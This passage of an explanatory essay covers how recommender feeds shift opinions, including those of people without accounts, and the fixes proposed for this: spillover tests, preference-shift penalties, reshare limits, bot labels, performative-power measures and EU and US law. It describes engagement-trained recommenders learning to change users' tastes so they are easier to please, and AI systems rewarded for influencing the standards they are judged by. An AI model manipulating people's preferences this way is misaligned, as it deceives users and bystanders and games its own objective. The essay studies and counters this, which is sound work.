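In the three-person calculation, Carla had no account and so no setting to switch off, yet her opinion moved by 0.033, or by 0.045 once the service had learned from Ben. Her protection depends on whether other people use the service, which they decide for their own reasons. If Ana left, the effect on Carla would disappear, and if only Ben left, it would fall back to 0.033.

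Those people have too little reason to leave. Without the loop, the feed moved the three opinions by a total of 0.333, and 30 per cent of that was the change in Ben's and Carla's opinions, which Ana may not consider when she decides whether the feed is worth having. Even if a random 5 per cent of users left, the feed's average effect on people without accounts would fall by only about 5 per cent under the averaging rule.

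Leaving does not fully protect the person who leaves, either. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, model a user who monitors their own opinion and becomes less likely to click on recommendations when it has drifted too far from where it started. They prove that if the combined influence of the feed and friends is strong enough, this user's chance of clicking falls towards zero. But the feed can still influence the user through friends who keep clicking.

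In this model, a person who clicks moves to a weighted average of their original opinion, their friends' opinions and the recommendation. For a person who doesn't click, the recommendation has no weight, and the other two weights are scaled up to sum to 1. Suppose the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, everyone in a large group starts at 0, and the feed always recommends 1. If everyone clicks, they all settle at 0.2 / (1 − 0.3) = 0.286. If one person then stops clicking, their friends' weight rises to 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375, and that person settles at 0.375 × 0.286 = 0.107. Stopping removes 63 per cent of the shift in their opinion, and the rest still reaches them through friends.

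Quitting also means losing whatever the user enjoyed about the recommendations, so it suits only people who care a lot about keeping their original opinion. They must also notice that their opinion has drifted, but people persuaded by a feed often think they simply learned something, which is sometimes true.

### Testing for spillover before launch

A company could look for the problem before anyone has to opt out. It could randomly assign clusters of friends to a new ranking or the existing one, then survey people without accounts whom the users had named. A large service could recruit the nearly 900 people in each group needed to detect a shift like Carla's. The main drawback is delay, and a company that tests carefully may fall behind a rival that doesn't.

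The test has to continue after the recommender retrains, because immediate results can miss later changes in engagement. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment on a content moderation campaign meant to do social good. The campaign changed what people engaged with, the recommender learned from that behaviour, and the platform became more engaging, even after the campaign had ended. The evidence that the recommender was responsible is indirect. The researchers use changes in what people's feeds contained, and in how often people acted on what they saw, to rule out simple persuasion or novelty.

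A service can also weaken the loop by not training on behaviour that its own push produced. If it kept using its estimate of Ben's opinion from before it tilted Ana's feed, Carla would end at 0.033 instead of 0.045. But the feed would then also ignore changes of mind unrelated to the platform.

### Penalising the shifts a system causes

An *induced preference shift* is a change in what a person wants that the recommender causes. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) explains why a recommender might cause one without anybody intending it. A system trained to maximise engagement over a long period does better if people become easier to please, for example by developing a strong taste for something the service has plenty of. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) extends the worry to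 AI systems in general. If a system can change the standards people judge it by, several existing training methods may reward questionable influence.

Carroll and colleagues propose a remedy in four steps:

1. Train a model on records of what users saw and chose, so that it can predict how their preferences change.
2. Use it to simulate how those preferences would develop under a new recommender, before any real person sees the recommendations.
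3. Simulate the same users with recommendations picked at random, as a rough stand-in for having no recommender.
4. Score each item a user picks by three sets of preferences: those they have now, those they started with, and those they would have developed under random recommendations. Train the recommender to raise all three scores.

Suppose Ana now rates the posts she clicks on at 8 out of 10, but would have rated them at 1 when she joined. An ordinary engagement score would count only the 8. The proposed score would also count the 1, so changing her taste would raise the recommender's score by less.

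Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users. The "long-term" recommender in the table maximised total engagement over time, and the "short-term" one optimised only for the next choice.

| Recommender | Score by current preferences (engagement) | Score by starting preferences | Score by preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
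| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |
| Short-term, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Short-term, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |

Without a penalty, the long-term recommender left people enjoying things they would not have valued at all before. The penalty largely prevented this but reduced engagement by 30 per cent. Carroll and colleagues call that loss slight, but it might matter to a company that sells advertising. The short-term recommender lost no engagement, but they describe its behaviour under the penalty as somewhat arbitrary. They also designed the simulation so that manipulating users would benefit the recommender, which may not be true of every real service.

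The method follows each user separately and leaves out friends. Suppose an auditor simulates random recommendations for Ana while Ben's feed stays tilted. Anything Ben passes on to her then appears in both simulations, so the auditor would count it as part of her natural development. To measure influence through friends, the auditor would have to randomise everyone's feed at once and add people like Carla, about whom the service has no records.

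*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a budget instead of a penalty. The budget limits how far a system may move a person's preferences from a baseline over a whole period, and how far it may move them in a single step. Under the averaging rule, a cap on every user's shift would also protect Carla, because she can't move further than the people she listens to. Under a threshold rule, the cap might not protect her, because a slight push on one neighbour was enough to make a whole street sign the petition.

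Both proposals need a baseline, and choosing one is a value judgement. Random recommendations are not neutral if most of the available posts come from one side. Staying the same is also not always good for people. Carroll and colleagues say they do not want a system that tries to keep preferences fixed, and that their method will penalise some harmless changes.

### Limiting what people reshare

A reshare button lets people pass on a post without writing anything. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues removed reshared posts from the feeds of a random set of consenting Facebook users for three months during the 2020 American election (*Reshares on social media amplify political news*, 2023). These users saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and clicked on partisan news less often. By the end, they also knew less about the news, but their political attitudes had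 not changed significantly.

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports another experiment from the same election. Researchers reduced the number of posts 23,377 users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third. These users saw more posts from the other side and less uncivil language, but the change had no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes, including belief in false claims.

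The two experiments are good evidence that changing one person's feed for a few months has little effect on their political opinions. They are much weaker evidence about the effect of a limit that applies to everyone, because most of the participants' friends still had ordinary feeds and could pass on what they read there.

A limit for everyone could have a much larger effect on how far posts travel. Suppose each reshare leads to 0.9 further reshares on average, so that one reshare produces a total of 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10, counting itself. If a confirmation screen deters one resharer in ten, each reshare leads to only 0.81 more, and the total falls to 5.3. For a post that relies on a page's own followers, where each reshare leads to only 0.2 more, the same screen lowers the total from 1.25 to 1.22. A small obstacle therefore reduces resharing most for content that spreads through long chains.

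Misinformation on Facebook in 2020 seems to have spread through long chains of individual users, according to González-Bailón's *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook*. Other posts spread mainly from Pages, which broadcast to many people at once. The Annenberg School for Communication's *A New Study Uncovers How Information Spread on Facebook* reports that about 1 per cent of users made most of the misinformation reshares, which reached millions of others. Facebook had aimed its moderation mostly at Pages and Groups. The spread of misinformation fell sharply when moderation was most aggressive, although timing alone cannot show that moderation was the cause.

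Limiting a share button cannot stop Ana from repeating a post in her own words. The limit affects only what passes between friends on the platform, which does not include the conversation between Ben and Carla.

### Recommending with the whole network in mind

An ordinary recommender picks posts that match what a person already thinks. In *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization*, Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues (2026) propose matching posts to the average opinion of everyone within a chosen number of steps of that person. If all three people in the example have accounts, with Ana at 1 and Ben and Carla at 0, the ordinary recommender would show Ben posts near 0. A recommender set to one step would average all three opinions and show him posts near 0.33.

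Schüepp and colleagues simulated 600 users and 50 content creators, who also adapted to their audiences. Showing users posts that matched their own opinions gathered them into separate clusters around particular creators. Averaging over three steps removed much of the clustering and left users fairly satisfied, but averaging over six steps left them much less satisfied. The study measured satisfaction by how close the posts were to a user's own opinion, so almost any increase in variety would reduce it, though real people may enjoy some disagreement.

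This design may reduce division, but it doesn't limit influence through other people and could add to it. Ana's opinion now reaches Ben through the feed as well as directly from Ana. If the service has already tilted what most of his network thinks, the average will be tilted too. A narrower spread of opinion also doesn't show that a platform is steering people less, because the prediction loop that Wu and colleagues modelled narrows it too.

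### Labelling artificial accounts

Labelling an account as a bot may make it harder for the bot to start conversations, since recipients of the Reddit awards seldom replied to the bot that disclosed what it was. Oda and colleagues conclude that such labels are essential. Labelled bots can still be useful, since bots helped groups solve the colour game even when the players knew that machines were taking part.

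However, the label stays with the account, so if Ben repeats a labelled bot's argument to Carla, she doesn't see the label. Operators who want to deceive people also have the most reason to leave it off. Reddit developers have an informal code of putting "bot" in an account's name, but following it is voluntary. Oda and colleagues used several human-looking accounts, and after six months Reddit had quietly restricted two of them but not the others. Enforcing a stricter rule would require a detector, which would flag some real people's accounts.

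### Measuring how far a platform can move people

Regulators cannot examine every service equally closely, so it would help to know which ones can change people's behaviour the most. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a measure. For each action a firm could take, such as adopting a new ranking, it asks how far each user's behaviour would move and averages the distances over all users. The firm's *performative power* is the largest such average:

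performative power = maximum over possible actions of [average over users of the distance between current behaviour and behaviour under that action].

Suppose three people watch 10, 20 and 30 minutes of political video a day, and would watch 14, 18 and 30 under a new ranking. Their viewing would change by 4, 2 and 0 minutes, an average of 2. If nothing else the firm could do would change viewing more on average, its performative power over this behaviour is 2 minutes.

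Nobody can test every possible action, but the effect of any one action gives a minimum for the firm's influence. An experiment also shows each person only one ranking, so in this example it would measure an average rise in viewing of 0.67 minutes, which is still a valid minimum even though increases and decreases partly cancel out. Hardt and colleagues suggest using existing studies of display order in the same way. If moving an item to the top of a page gets it more clicks, the firm can redirect at least that much attention.

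Investigators can use this approach without knowing how the ranking works or what the firm wants. *Performative Prediction* (2023) points out that they can use it in advance, to ask whether a platform could plausibly cause a particular change, or afterwards, to measure the effect of something the platform did. In the theoretical market that Hardt and colleagues analyse, a monopoly has the most power, and competition between two firms with interchangeable services can reduce a firm's power to zero because people can leave. Carla can't leave, so competition helps her only through its effect on users such as Ana.

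Estimates that ignore peers may be too low. Wu and colleagues warn that standard causal designs might underestimate performative power, and the three-person example shows how. The tilted feed moved Ana by 0.233. An investigator who assumed it moved nobody else would put the average over the three people at 0.078. Counting Ben and Carla raises this to 0.111, and allowing the service to retrain on Ben raises it to 0.127. The first estimate is 61 per cent of the last. The definition also covers only people who interact with the firm, so counting Carla would require extending it.

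An estimate that ignores peers can also be too high, as it was in the Kenyan cash-transfer programme, so a regulator should not treat it as a guaranteed minimum.

### The European ban on manipulative AI

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has applied since February 2025. It bans an AI system that meets all of these conditions:

- it uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques;
- the aim or effect is to materially distort the behaviour of a person or group by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision;
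- they take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken;
- this causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to "that person, another person or group of persons".

Harm to someone who doesn't use the system therefore counts. If a companion manipulated Ana into cutting off her husband and he suffered serious psychological harm, he would be "another person" under the ban. Carla's case is much weaker because a feed tuned for attention may not use a purposefully manipulative technique, and becoming less opposed to a car ban is hardly a significant harm.

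A recital, which guides how courts read the act, adds that the harm need not be intended and may build up over time. It also says that ordinary, lawful advertising is not in itself manipulation. The European Commission's non-binding 2025 guidelines likewise leave lawful persuasion outside the ban. They advise authorities to consider the scale of the harm, its cumulative effects and whether it can be undone. One could therefore argue that many small effects add up to significant harm to a group, but the other conditions for the ban would still apply.

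Anyone who suspects a breach, including Carla, can complain to a national authority. Proving the breach is harder, because the company has the logs and even a perfect experiment shows only the average effect, not why one person made a particular decision. The words "reasonably likely" help, because an authority could rely on evidence about people in Carla's position without proving that she herself was harmed. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

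### European duties for large platforms

The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess the systemic risks that come from the design or working of their services, take measures to reduce them, and pay for an independent audit every year, according to *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025), a study of online advertising.

Article 34 lists the risks, which include negative effects on fundamental rights, public debate, elections and public health. These are harms to society, so effects on people without accounts can count. Companies must also assess risks before they launch any function likely to have a critical impact on those risks, which gives regulators a basis for demanding spillover tests. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) notes that recital 90 of the act invites platforms to involve the groups that the risks affect.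 Those groups could include people without accounts, but the recital does not require platforms to involve them. In the United Kingdom, which has its own system of risk assessments, the regulator Ofcom makes a similar recommendation.

What counts as proof is unclear. *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) finds the rules on audits ambiguous in several respects, although a company must correct any deficiencies an audit reveals and document how it did so. *Click, Branch, Audit* (2026) warns that there are no shared standards for turning an auditor's tests into evidence about people's rights. A company could therefore submit an ordinary test of individual users, in which influence between friends cancels out, and report that it found almost no effect. Carla could not easily challenge that report, because the act gives the rights to complain and to seek compensation to "recipients of the service", meaning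 people who use it.

Article 38 requires the same large services to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not use profiling, such as a chronological feed. This option acts on the link between the system and Ana, but only if she chooses it. In October 2025, a court in Amsterdam ordered Meta to let Dutch users keep their choice of such a feed, after the digital rights group Bits of Freedom complained that Facebook and Instagram kept switching people back. A list of the most popular posts would also qualify, so a feed without profiling isn't necessarily neutral. The experiment on X suggests that switching may come too late if the ranked feed has already changed whom people follow.

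Regulators have so far learned little from enforcement about influence on people outside a service. The fine on X concerned its blue checkmarks, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. In February 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had broken the act with features such as endless scrolling, autoplay and its highly personalised recommender. That case is closer to the subject, but it concerns the harm that compulsive use does to users themselves.

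### Bot-disclosure laws in the United States

California passed an early bot-disclosure law in 2018. As passed, it forbids using a bot to mislead someone in the state about its artificial identity, if the purpose is to deceive that person in order to sell something or influence a vote in an election. An operator who clearly discloses the bot is not liable. A covert campaign about a referendum might fall under the law, but one about a council's decision on a car ban probably would not.

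The law protects the person the bot communicates with. If a covert account misleads Ben and he persuades Carla, the violation is deceiving Ben. Someone would have to show that software ran the account, who controlled it and what they meant to achieve, and public posts are rarely enough to show all this. The law does not expressly give private individuals the right to sue.

Newer laws cover companion chatbots. New York requires operators to remind users that they are not talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours if it continues. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires a notice if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human. Anyone who "suffers injury in fact" from a violation can sue. This right is not expressly limited to users, so a user's husband could try to sue. But he would have to show that the missing notice injured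 him, and a chatbot that discloses that it is an AI can still give advice that damages a marriage.

### Speech, and influence worth keeping

All of these limits affect what people see, so they raise questions about free speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court indicated that a platform engages in protected expression when it selects and arranges posts according to its own standards. It left open whether the same is true of a feed that responds only to how users behave, such as one tuned purely for attention. In the EU, platforms must consider rights such as freedom of expression when they assess risks, so excessive restriction can itself count as a risk.

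The objection is stronger against some limits than others. A rule about what the feed promotes to Ana restricts the company but leaves her free to read and say what she likes. A cap on reshares restricts Ana herself. A rule about what Ben may tell his sister would be intolerable, even if it worked well. This is a good reason to intervene as close to the system as possible, and to prefer testing the system and changing the recommender's goal over limiting what people pass on.

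Rules about content are riskier than rules about how posts spread. If a regulator can order a platform to reduce "negative effects on civic discourse", someone has to decide which effects are negative, and a government may be tempted to include criticism of itself. A confirmation screen on every reshare requires no such judgement, but it affects people without a large following more, because they depend more on long chains of reshares.

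Limits can also block influence that people benefit from. Health advice reached Honduran households that nobody had visited to give it, and Facebook's voting message probably brought out some voters through their close friends. The users who saw no reshares learned less about the news. An obstacle that cuts a chain of false rumours from 10 reshares to 5.3 also shortens a chain of warnings about contaminated water by the same amount. If useful messages were exempt, someone would again have to decide which messages are useful.

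A company or regulator can measure a limit's benefits and harms before making it permanent. For example, it could introduce the confirmation screen in only some towns, then survey people without accounts both there and in the other towns. It could ask them what they think of the car ban, whether they believe a false rumour that went round that month, and whether anyone told them to boil their water.
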